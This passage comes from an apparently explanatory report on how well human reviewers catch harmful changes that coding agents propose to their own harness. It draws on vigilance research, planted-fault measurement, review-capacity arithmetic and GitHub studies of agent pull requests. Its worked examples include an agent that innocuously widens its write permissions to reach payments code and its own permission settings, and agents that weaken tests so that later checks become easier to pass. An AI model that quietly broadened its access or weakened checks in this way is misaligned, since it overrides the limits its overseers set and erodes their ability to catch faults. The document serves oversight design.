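| Objects in simulated baggage (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner) | 7% | 30% (at 1%) |
| Guns and knives in luggage X-rays (Scientific American) | 20% | 40% (at 2%) |
| Tools among other objects (Fleck and Mitroff) | 10% | 31% (at 2%) |
| Cancers in mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 12% | 30% (at about 1%) |

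In the later session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic, so the signs were visible to trained people. The comparison isn't perfect, because the setting changed along with the share of cancers, but radiologists would presumably try harder with patients who seemed real.

There is a fairly simple explanation for much of this. Suppose each change gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Sound changes score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The reviewer flags anything above a threshold. If q is the share of changes that are harmful, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall is

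threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − q) / q).

| Share of changes that are harmful | Best threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

This reviewer is equally good at telling harmful changes from sound ones in every row. When harmful changes are rare, the reviewer needs much stronger evidence before a change is more likely to be harmful than sound, so it lets nine out of ten harmful changes through and is still right about 99% of the time. That is sensible only if missing a harmful change is no worse than rejecting a sound one. If it is 99 times as bad, the best threshold when 1% of changes are harmful goes back to 1.0 and the detection rate to 84%, but the reviewer also rejects one sound change in six.

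People in experiments shift in the same direction as this model, but not as far. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Wolfe thinks people have little voluntary control over this shift, so reminding reviewers that the work is important may achieve very little.

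### Evidence against a simple rarity effect

Fleck and Mitroff think that in many of these misses, people saw the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They gave half of their 20 participants a key to take back the previous answer. When only 2% of displays contained a target, participants without the key missed 31% of targets. Those with the key missed 10%, the same as when 10% of displays contained a target.

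That fits permission prompts quite well, since people can click "approve" in an instant. Fleck and Mitroff expected slower work such as radiology to avoid the problem, citing an earlier study that found no significant effect among radiologists. Evans and colleagues later found a significant effect in the clinic, so slow work is probably not immune. Still, a team could easily wait an hour or so before merging an approved change, so that reviewers have time to withdraw their approval.

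The published effect is also probably too large. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies reported more extreme results, a common sign that journals have left out weaker results. The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Code reviewers rarely learn this so quickly, so they may shift less than people in those experiments.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one by one without feedback and broadened a category as its members became rare. A reviewer who did this would start objecting to trivial changes, raising the false alarm rate.

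Boredom may cause more misses than people's adjustment to the odds. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them, after a quarter of the displays, whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering could account for most of the low-prevalence effect. This is one online experiment that relied on self-reports, but if the result holds up, breaks and variety should help more than warnings.

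### Long sessions and trust in automation

In the 1940s, Mackworth began research on how time on watch affects attention. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the work since then, which shows that people become less likely to detect brief signals the longer they keep watch. The decline typically sets in within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to a summary in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

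Unlike a radar blip, a diff stays on the screen, so these times are only a rough guide to code review. The reason for the decline is also unclear. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a detection rate can fall either because people see less or because they demand more evidence before they respond. Either could explain the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study, and only the testers' false alarm rate could help to show which.

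Automation complacency further reduces attention when a person supervises a system that is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 research review found that people monitor such systems less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, that both experts and beginners do this, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

An automatic gate therefore makes harmful changes rarer among those the reviewer sees, which can make them much harder to spot. Suppose one change in 100 is harmful and the gate removes 89% of the harmful ones. The reviewer then sees about one harmful change in 900, or about 0.11%, and can reasonably think the gate has already dealt with the problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only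 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The gate is still worth having because it stops most of the harm, but the team shouldn't count on the reviewer to catch much of the rest.

### Fewer decisions and shorter sessions

One response is to ask people for fewer, more consequential decisions. Instead of confirming every file edit, the shop's reviewer could approve or refuse a plan to shorten the agent's testing, then read the small diff that carries it out. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with this kind of question. Removing routine approvals also increases the share of remaining decisions that deserve attention.

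Half an hour is a cautious limit for reviewing a monotonous queue without a break, because vigilance tends to fall soon. Reviewers reading varied and interesting changes can probably continue for the hour or more that code review guides allow. Rotation gives each reviewer a rest and brings in someone fresh, but the next person faces the same run of harmless changes. The evidence for breaks and rotation comes from laboratory work, and neither has a proven schedule for code review.

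*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other ideas that have done badly in visual search experiments. The low-prevalence effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Adding a second reader has had mixed results. The earlier estimate that a second reader raises detection from 20% to 36% assumes that the two make independent mistakes, but two people who have both read a hundred harmless changes may well relax together.

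### Planted faults as a measure of reviewers

A team can measure how well its reviewers catch faults by planting some in their normal work. Many airports do this with software that inserts images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. Under EU rules, many airports must retrain screeners who score below a minimum.

The score is reliable only if the fake threats are realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average hit rate of 88% at one airport. But 51 screeners who rated 600 of the images judged that about a third had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to spot the fakes, their scores will overstate how well they detect real threats.

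Planted targets can also improve detection, within limits. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, the detection rate for the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when the researchers added displays with a known target. In another, people searched for two letters, and planting only one of them did not improve detection of the other. If a team plants only permission changes, its reviewers may get better at catching those but no better at noticing a missing test. These experiments also used far more planted targets than a working team could tolerate, so it is safer to use planting to measure detection than to rely on it to improve detection.

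For harness changes, someone outside the review team should write the planted faults and model them on changes that could do real damage, such as a dropped test, a wider permission or a filter that hides errors. The faults should arrive through the usual queue, under the usual agent's name, with a normal description. The merge system must block them even if the reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that faults are being planted, but not when, and should be told after each decision whether the change contained one. The team also needs to plant sound changes of similar size to measure false alarms.

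Suppose the shop plants 20 faults and its reviewers catch eight. The measured detection rate is p = 8/20 = 40%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples, gives the uncertainty. For n planted faults and 95% confidence, with z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With these numbers, the expression becomes (0.496 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or 22% to 61%.

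| Planted faults | Caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 20 | 13 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% to 50% |

Twenty planted faults are enough to show that review is failing badly, or that it works fairly well on faults of this kind, but not to compare two reviewers or judge a modest improvement. If the shop shortens its sessions and the reviewers then catch 12 of the next 20, the gain of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The formula treats each fault as an independent trial, so the real uncertainty is larger if a few reviewers of very different ability handled most of the faults.

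The same formula gives the false alarm rate. If reviewers reject three out of 20 sound changes, the rate is 15%, with an interval of 5% to 36%.

At 20 changes a day, with one planted fault in every 50 changes, the shop would need 50 working days to get its 20 results. Planting faults more often would give an answer sooner, but the reviewers would probably do better than usual because faults would be less rare.

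The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many harmful changes the reviewers missed. If they caught six real ones over the same 50 days, a detection rate of 40% implies about 6/0.4 = 15 in total, so about nine reached the agent. Using the ends of the interval gives a range of four to 21 missed changes. Both estimates assume that the real faults were about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

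## Working out whether reviewers have enough hours

A team can use planted faults to measure how well reviewers do on the changes they read, but it also needs to know how many changes they have time to read. It can work this out with a simple calculation from four numbers before it lets an agent change its own harness.

Let n be the number of harness changes that arrive in a day, L their average length in lines, r the reading rate in lines an hour, and H the hours that all the reviewers together can give to these changes in a day. Each day's changes take n × L / r hours to read, so the load on the reviewers, as a share of their capacity, is

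u = (n × L) / (r × H).

At a load below 100%, the reviewers can on average read everything. Above 100% they can't, no matter how well they organise the queue.

### Choosing the four numbers

The repository's records for the past few weeks will give n and L. L has to be the mean length, because multiplying it by the number of changes gives the total number of lines. A median would hide the effect of a few very long changes, which may contain most of the lines. Notes that an agent writes to its own memory belong in the count if later jobs follow them.

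The reading rate should come from research on careful reading, not from the team's own logs. Reviewers who are short of time read faster to finish, so a rate taken from the logs would make almost any load look manageable.

H should leave out the time the same people spend reviewing other code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on review, or 34 minutes of an eight-hour day. People can do more than they would like, but a plan that requires several times that much will be hard to sustain.

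Repeat readings also count. If reviewers send back a quarter of the changes and later read them again in full, the load rises by 25%, and having two people read every change doubles it. (One pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty review rounds overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and no person could have reread it each time.)

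### Forty changes a day and five reviewers

Suppose the shop now runs several agents that together propose 40 harness changes a day, averaging 150 lines each. Five reviewers each have 1.5 hours a day and read 300 lines an hour. The research supports that speed only for routine code that the reader knows well.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that arrive in a day | 40 × 150 | 6,000 |
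| Hours needed to read them | 6,000 / 300 | 20 |
| Reviewer hours in a day | 5 × 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Lines the reviewers can read | 7.5 × 300 | 2,250 |
| Load | 20 / 7.5 | 267% |
| Daily growth of the backlog | 6,000 − 2,250 | 3,750 lines |
| Speed needed to read everything | 6,000 / 7.5 | 800 lines an hour |

The backlog grows by 25 changes a day. After 20 working days it contains 500 changes, totaling 75,000 lines. If the reviewers take changes in order, they will reach a change submitted at the end of day 20 about 33 working days later. By then the agents will have proposed another 1,300.

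These numbers are optimistic for changes that could affect safety. At 200 lines an hour, the same work takes 30 hours a day and the load is 400%. At 100 lines an hour, the load is 800%.

Few teams would let a queue grow like this. The reviewers would more likely speed up to 800 lines an hour, which would keep the queue empty. The simple model used earlier for a hurried review gives a rough estimate of the share of faults they would find. If they have time to read 37.5% of the lines carefully and spot half of the faults there, they find about 19% of all the faults. A manager who watches only waiting times may therefore not notice that the team has too few reviewers.

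### Why waits grow before the reviewers are fully booked

A team with a load of 95% can, on average, read everything, but its changes may still wait for days. One missed day shows why. Suppose all the reviewers are away for a day, so that a day's worth of changes piles up. In units of the team's daily capacity, that pile is u. From the next day the reviewers have to read the new changes as well, which leaves only 1 − u of their capacity for the pile. They need

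u / (1 − u)

days to clear it. At a load of 50% that is one day, and at 95% it is 19.

Ordinary variation in how many changes arrive each day, and in how long each takes to read, has the same effect on a smaller scale. When the load is light, reviewers clear a morning's backlog by the afternoon, but when it is heavy, the next backlog starts before they have cleared the last one. Unused time on a quiet day doesn't help, because nobody can review a change that hasn't arrived yet.

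The same fraction appears in a standard formula from queueing theory. With a single reviewer, if changes arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait is u / (1 − u) times the average review time. At 300 lines an hour, a 150-line change takes half an hour to read, which gives the following waits.

| Load | Days to recover from one missed day | Average wait, in reviewing hours | Average wait at 1.5 reviewing hours a day |
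|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | a third of a day |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 1.3 days |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 3 days |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 6.3 days |
| 99% | 99 | 49.5 | 33 days |

Changes will wait less time than this if five reviewers share one queue, since whoever is free takes the next change, but waits still rise steeply as the reviewers near full load. Agents may lengthen the waits by submitting in bursts. For example, a self-modification loop that runs overnight could deliver all its edits at nine in the morning.

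At a load of 100% or more, the wait has no stable average. A reasonable limit to plan for is a load of about 80%. The exact figure is a matter of judgement, but raising the load from 80% to 95% makes the wait nearly five times longer, while the reviewers read only about a fifth more.

### Which input closes the gap

The shop can work out how far it would have to move each number if it left the others alone.

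| Input | Now | For a load of 100% | For a load of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a day | 40 | 15 | 12 |
| Average lines per change | 150 | 56 | 45 |
| Reviewers | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| Hours per reviewer per day | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Lines read in an hour | 300 | 800 | 1,000 |

Faster reading would close the gap in the calculation but not in practice. Reviewing for four or five hours a day would take up at least half of each person's working time, and the evidence on attention suggests that reviewers would be less effective in the later hours. Nearly tripling the number of reviewers would work if the shop could find nine more people who understand the harness, but it would need even more whenever it added agents.

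Shorter changes reduce the reviewers' load only if the agents write less code in total. If the agents split each 150-line change into three of 50 lines, the reviewers receive 120 changes a day and still have 6,000 lines to read, though small changes may be easier to review well.

The last input, the number of changes, is the easiest for the shop to control. A loop can test many versions and submit only the best one for review. The research system Meta-Harness evaluates about 60 harnesses in a typical run, and a reviewer who had to approve only the winner would do one review. This cuts review time by less than a factor of 60, because the winning diff can contain edits from many rounds and may well be long.

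The shop could also set a daily limit for each agent. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes such limits for Meta's automated sources of code changes, ranging from 10 to 2,000 diffs a day for each type of task. Meta applies them to changes that can go in without human review, but the idea suits human reviewers even better. The agents would hold any work over the limit and could use the time to discard weak proposals.

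Combining measures is more realistic than relying on any single one. With a sixth reviewer and 20 changes a day of 100 lines each, the shop would have 2,000 lines to review each day, and its reviewers could read 2,700, a load of 74%.

### How fast the volume is growing

The best figures for a single large company come from Meta. Adams and colleagues report that the number of significant lines in each diff merged by a person rose by 105.9% over one year. Diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that increase to agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, though they don't say by how much. Some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

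Both measures rose, so each developer almost certainly produces more lines for others to read than before. Multiplying the two growth figures gives a threefold rise (2.059 × 1.51 = 3.1), but that is only a guess. It would be correct if both figures described the same diffs and the first was growth in the mean. Adams and colleagues don't say whether the first figure is for the mean or the median, and it covers only diffs that people landed, while the count of diffs may include others.

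Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports faster growth. The typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic describes human code review as "a new bottleneck". A team could absorb an eightfold increase without more hours or faster reading only if it had started out using no more than 12.5% of its available review hours.

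Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, looks at how large the overstatement might be. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. That range comes from only ten developers using much older models. If the true factor at Anthropic were 1.83, roughly the middle of the range, the eightfold rise in lines would mean about a 4.4-fold rise in what the code does.

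Reviewers still have to read the extra lines to find out that they add nothing, so the caveat weakens the productivity claim much more than the claim about review load. However, Kwa thinks some of the extra code may be barely useful tools that nobody would have written by hand, and a team can reasonably review a throwaway chart less carefully than a permission check.

Kwa puts Anthropic's output per person at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If a review team's work grew at that rate, its load would rise from a comfortable 80% of capacity to 256% in six months. A capacity test is therefore worth repeating every month, or whenever the team switches to a new model.

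Most organisations are under less pressure than this. The developer-analytics company DX looked at more than 400 organisations in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) and found that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. This 64% increase is well short of the near-doubling in the title. A separate DX report found that the median number of pull requests per engineer per week rose from 1.42 to 1.94 over four quarters, while review turnaround got worse.

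A typical engineer may still have enough hours for review, although Houck, who writes for DX, concludes from such figures that "the math doesn't work". Suppose the mean pull request is 360 lines, five times the median. At 1.94 pull requests a week, each engineer produces about 700 lines for a colleague to read. Reading them at 300 lines an hour takes 2.3 hours, less than the 2.8 hours a week developers say they would ideally spend on review. At the slower speeds that suit safety-critical code, it would take between 3.5 and seven hours.

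DX's *The Microsoft outage was a warning we can’t ignore* reports that the organisations with the most AI-written code wait 105% longer for a first review. If reading time isn't the main limit, these organisations may differ from the rest in other ways, or their reviews may be piling up with the few people who know a certain part of the code. A team should also calculate the load separately for each group of reviewers, because the average could be 60% while the only person who understands the permission system is at 150%.

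Google DeepMind's experience also suggests that agents don't necessarily overwhelm reviewers. In October 2026 the company reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). When every change takes some of a person's time to produce, people's working hours limit how many changes can arrive. The person who steered a change also knows something about it before the review starts. But a colleague still has to read the diff, because steering an agent doesn't check its work. The published self-modification loops run with nobody steering, so people's working hours don't limit how many changes they produce.

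### When the number of lines misleads

The formula treats every line as equally hard to review, which is a poor assumption for harness changes. Some long diffs need very little reading. If an agent renames a tool throughout the harness, the diff may contain 1,000 lines that all make the same substitution. A reviewer can repeat the rename with a script and compare the results to find any line where the agent did something else. For changes that follow a fixed rule, Meta vets the rule once and doesn't review each diff it produces.

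A short diff can take far longer than its length suggests. The shop keeps its agent out of the payments code with a permission setting, and the agent might propose to simplify that setting:

```
- writable_folders: ["shop/catalogue", "shop/search"]
+ writable_folders: ["shop"]
```

At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would spend 24 seconds on these two lines. The edit looks like tidying up, and the reviewer has to look beyond the diff to see that the "shop" folder also contains the payments code. If the harness files are in the same folder, the agent could also rewrite its own permissions. The reviewer then needs to ask what the wider access is for and whether any other control would stop a bad edit to the payments code. Half an hour would be reasonable for this.

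Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*, a software company's account of its own review system, gives a similar pair of examples. A 12-line database change can lock a table of fifty million rows and take a service down, while a 3,000-line change that regenerates code from an updated specification carries almost no risk. A calculation based on lines would allow too little review time for the first and too much for the second. Rewind overstates the point when it says that risk has almost nothing to do with size, because a longer change written by hand has more places for a fault.

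A better estimate sorts the changes into types and gives each type its own review time. If n₁ changes of one type take t₁ hours each, n₂ of another take t₂ hours, and so on, the load is

u = (n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + …) / H.

The shop's 40 changes and 6,000 lines might break down as follows. The 15 minutes for a rename and the 30 minutes for a prompt or permission edit are assumptions. A team should replace them with its own timings from unhurried reviews.

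| Type of change | Changes | Lines | Hours by line count | Hours by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical renames | 4 | 4,000 | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary code | 26 | 1,950 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Prompt and permission edits | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Total | 40 | 6,000 | 20.0 | 12.5 |

The review load falls from 267% to 167%. Prompt and permission edits now take 40% of the review time, though they make up less than 1% of the lines. A team that planned by line count would set aside only ten minutes a day to review all ten of these edits.

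The five reviewers are still five hours short every day. Once they have dealt with the renames and the prompt and permission edits, they have an hour and a half left, enough for six of the 26 ordinary changes.

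## What happens to agents' pull requests in review

A team that is short of review hours either leaves some changes unread or reads them too fast. Few outsiders can see which of these a company does, but on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, anyone can look up who commented on a pull request and when the project merged it. Researchers have used these records to study how people handle agents' changes, though the records reveal little about how carefully anyone read them.

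### The AIDev dataset

Much of this research uses a collection of 932,791 pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. The pull requests are by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and come from 116,211 repositories. Only 33,596 include comments, review verdicts and diffs, so studies of review use this subset. It covers 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

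Li and colleagues' paper on the first version of the dataset, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), lists the searches they used to find agents' work. They looked for branch names that start with "codex/", for Devin's own account, and for a line that credits Claude as co-author. AIDev therefore misses agents' work that carries no such mark, along with private repositories and any code that was added without a pull request.

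The smaller set is also fairly old, and most of it comes from one agent. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests (65%), and Claude Code wrote only 459. Codex came out in May 2025 and data collection stopped on 1 August, so findings about "agents" in AIDev mostly describe Codex in its first eleven weeks.

### How many get a review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 20,621 of 33,596 agents' pull requests had no recorded review, which is the source of the often-repeated 61% figure. Other agents were the only reviewers of another 7,625. A person took part in reviewing 5,350, or 16%.

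The 61% is probably too high, because Duma and colleagues count any pull request without comments as unreviewed. They point out that a maintainer may have read it and said nothing. They also seem to have counted only some of the comments. Their total of 39,122 is exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev, which stores 28,875 verdicts, such as approvals, and 19,450 comments on particular lines in separate tables. Some of the pull requests they count as unreviewed may well have a recorded approval.

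The figure also says nothing about whether people treat agents' work differently, because it has no human changes to compare with. For some of the repositories, AIDev also has a sample of pull requests written by people. Duma and colleagues give the figures for these shared repositories, and subtraction gives the rest:

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review |
|---|---|---|
| By agents, all repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% |
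| By agents, repositories without a human sample | 23,980 | 74.4% |
| By agents, shared repositories | 9,616 | 28.9% |
| By people, shared repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% |

In the shared repositories, agents' changes got a review slightly more often than people's. A person took part in reviewing almost the same share of each, 30.1% of agents' changes and 30.8% of people's. Most of the 61% therefore comes from repositories where it is unknown how people's changes fared, so comparing the first row with the last doesn't show that projects neglect agents' changes.

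More recent data show that human review of agents' changes has become much more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the full pull request history, up to February 2026, of 2,860 repositories that had changes by both agents and people. In mid-2025, these projects merged over half of the agents' changes without any human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's changes, which stayed at about 14%.

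How often agents' changes go unreviewed varies widely by type of change. In projects that sometimes merge without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests got no human review, compared with 41% of refactorings (rewrites that should leave behaviour alone) and 25% of bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose what to review by how risky it looks. That is reasonable for most software, since a bad test doesn't break the product. In a harness, however, later changes often have to pass the tests, so an agent that weakens a test makes every later review harder.

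Reviews can become more common without becoming more careful. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which individual reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time. Both this and the rise in reviews could be real if projects now send more changes to reviewers who look at each one less closely.

### Who does the reviewing

Many of these reviews come from the person who started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by the people who took part in the discussion, and averaged the shares across projects:

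| People in the discussion | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' changes get more independent review than people's depends on how the second row is interpreted. If the agent is the author, the developer who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes had one, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is a tool, that developer is checking their own work, and the figure for agents falls to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

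The lower figure is safer to use for a harness change. A developer who asked the shop's agent to fix bugs faster would probably welcome its edit to run fewer tests. Knowing the purpose of the edit helps them review it, but they also share the assumption that made it look like a good idea.

### What reviewers write

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Its best-known result is that human reviewers' conversations are 11.8% longer when an agent wrote the code than when a person did. The comparison uses 6,519 conversations about agents' code and 116,874 about people's. It excludes the other conversations, more than half of the data, because AI reviewers started them.

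The difference is also small in absolute terms. Conversations about people's code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The count includes the agent's own replies. In one 16-turn conversation, Copilot offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering. This evidence doesn't justify adding 12% to an estimate of review hours, since nobody timed the reading. Zhong and colleagues also count code as AI-written only if an agent's own account opened the pull request, so work that an agent submits under a developer's name counts as human.

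Reviewers also ask agents fewer questions. Requests to explain the code or the reason for it made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on people's code but 17% on agents' code. Duma and colleagues found a similar shift towards instructions. In the shared repositories, about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests told an AI tool to do something, such as "fix the lint failure", compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Such comments may be an efficient way to get code corrected, but the shop agent's edit to its testing instruction contains nothing to correct. The most useful comment on that edit would be a question about why the full test suite no longer matters.

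Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on specific lines of code, from 3,177 agent pull requests in AIDev, into twelve themes. Farrag (2026) reports in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that the most common of these themes was whether the code works correctly, followed by refactoring, documentation and style. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same study as showing that reviewers focus on style over deeper concerns. Both descriptions could be fair if correctness is the largest single theme but the other themes together account for more comments. That would match older research on code written by people, in which only about a fifth of review findings were faults that could make a program fail. The study did not include human-written changes for comparison, and a language model assigned the themes.

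Farrag set out to measure reviewers' knowledge of the rest of the project, which none of the twelve themes covers. His program checked whether each function or file that reviewers mentioned was in the repository before the change. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named something that already existed outside the change. In one case, an agent had documented a function, and the reviewer pointed out that people more often use another one, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched.

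Such comments are more common in bigger projects. The odds rise by a factor of 1.35 for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, so a share of 6.5% would become about 8.6% in a repository with ten times as many files. Reviewers of people's changes showed much the same pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two. The program misses many references, so the true share is probably higher. Still, only a small minority of comments show the kind of knowledge a reviewer needs to notice that a new output filter will break a check in another file.

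Agents may need such pointers because they tend to write new code even when a project already has something suitable. *More Code, Less Reuse*, by Huang and others, found this in one Python project, crewAI, according to Farrag. Reviewers there reacted to agents' contributions with more neutral or positive emotion than to people's. Clean-looking code may put reviewers at ease while adding duplicates that need maintenance later, but one project is weak evidence for that, and a reviewer who noticed the duplication might still write a friendly comment. Duplication matters in a harness because someone can tighten a safeguard in one place and forget the second copy.

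### Acceptance, speed and size

In the first version of AIDev, every agent had a lower acceptance rate than people did. Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,628 by people, all from repositories with at least 500 stars. The merged and rejected shares don't add up to 100%, presumably because the rest were still open when collection stopped, so the fourth column below gives the percentage of decided pull requests that were merged.

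| Author | Merged | Rejected | Merged, of those decided | Median hours to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% | 3.9 |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% | 0.3 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% | 6.9 |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% | 2.2 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% | 17.2 |

In this table, projects merge Codex's changes 13 times faster than people's but take more than four times as long to merge Copilot's as people's, so a researcher who studies only one of these agents can get the opposite result from someone who studies only the other. Copilot's acceptance rate is also lower than Devin's if open pull requests count as not accepted, but higher if they are left out.

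Acceptance also depends on the kind of work. Documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests but 8% of people's, and projects accepted 89% of Codex's documentation changes, well above its overall rate. A study that leaves out documentation will therefore show a lower acceptance rate for Codex.

The disagreement about size has a similar cause. Agarwal and colleagues list studies that found agents' changes to be larger than people's and others that found them smaller, with one study appearing in both groups. They note that much of this literature uses AIDev but reaches opposite conclusions about size, acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents, repositories and cut-offs each study includes.

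Studies agree more that projects merge large changes less often. Farrag cites two that found this for agents' pull requests, and in one of them it held for every agent. Large changes are often for harder tasks, so this doesn't prove that splitting up a change will get it merged. It also doesn't mean that reviewers understood the large changes better, since they may have rejected them because they didn't want to read them.

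Agarwal and colleagues doubt that more counting will settle these disputes, so they studied what developers say about review, using language models to help analyse 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. Their resulting theory is that agents' effect on review depends on how skilled the reviewers are, how deeply they read and how the team organises the work. This is plausible and would explain why projects differ so much, but it is based on what people wrote online and nobody has tested it yet.

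### What a silent or fast merge shows about safety

All these studies measure what happened around a change, and none planted faults in agents' pull requests, so they can't give a detection rate. When a project merges a change without comment, it may have accepted a serious fault, or a maintainer may have read every line and found nothing to say. An auditor can conclude only that the record contains no evidence of a check, which still matters if the auditor has to rely on one.

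Agarwal and colleagues cite two studies that examined whether the changes projects merged without comment were better than the rest. Neither could attribute the lack of comment to the quality of the code.

The time to merge is even harder to interpret. The median for Codex is 18 minutes, but that isn't necessarily hasty, because a developer may have watched the agent work and read the result before the pull request existed. Copilot opens its pull request before it has finished the work, so its times include the time the agent spent working. The reviewers' schedules matter too. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the number of comments and the time to merge from what is visible when a pull request opens, and had only modest success. They think this is because so much depends on who is available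 and how the team works.

A fast review is evidence that the reviewer did not read the change carefully if the change was long and new to them, because nobody can read 1,000 unfamiliar lines carefully in 18 minutes.

### Changes to instruction files

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary program code. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, isolate changes to part of a harness. From 2,246 repositories, they collected 2,870 pull requests that changed an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tells coding agents how to behave there. AI was involved in writing at least a third of the changes. Two annotators read nearly all the comments about these files, without knowing who had written each comment, and marked those that made a real point about the change.

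| What happened in review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No review by anyone but the author | 721 | 25.1% |
| Comments, but none about the instruction file | 949 | 33.1% |
| Comments about the file, but no real point | 408 | 14.2% |
| At least one real point about the file | 792 | 27.6% |

AI reviewers wrote some of these comments. In 197 of the 792 cases, no person reviewed the pull request, so people made a real point about the instruction file in at most 595 cases, or 21%.

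The result in the second row is probably due to the fact that 69% of the pull requests included other files alongside the instruction file, usually code, and the reviewers discussed those. A team that only checks whether each pull request has comments would count the instructions as reviewed even though nobody had discussed them.

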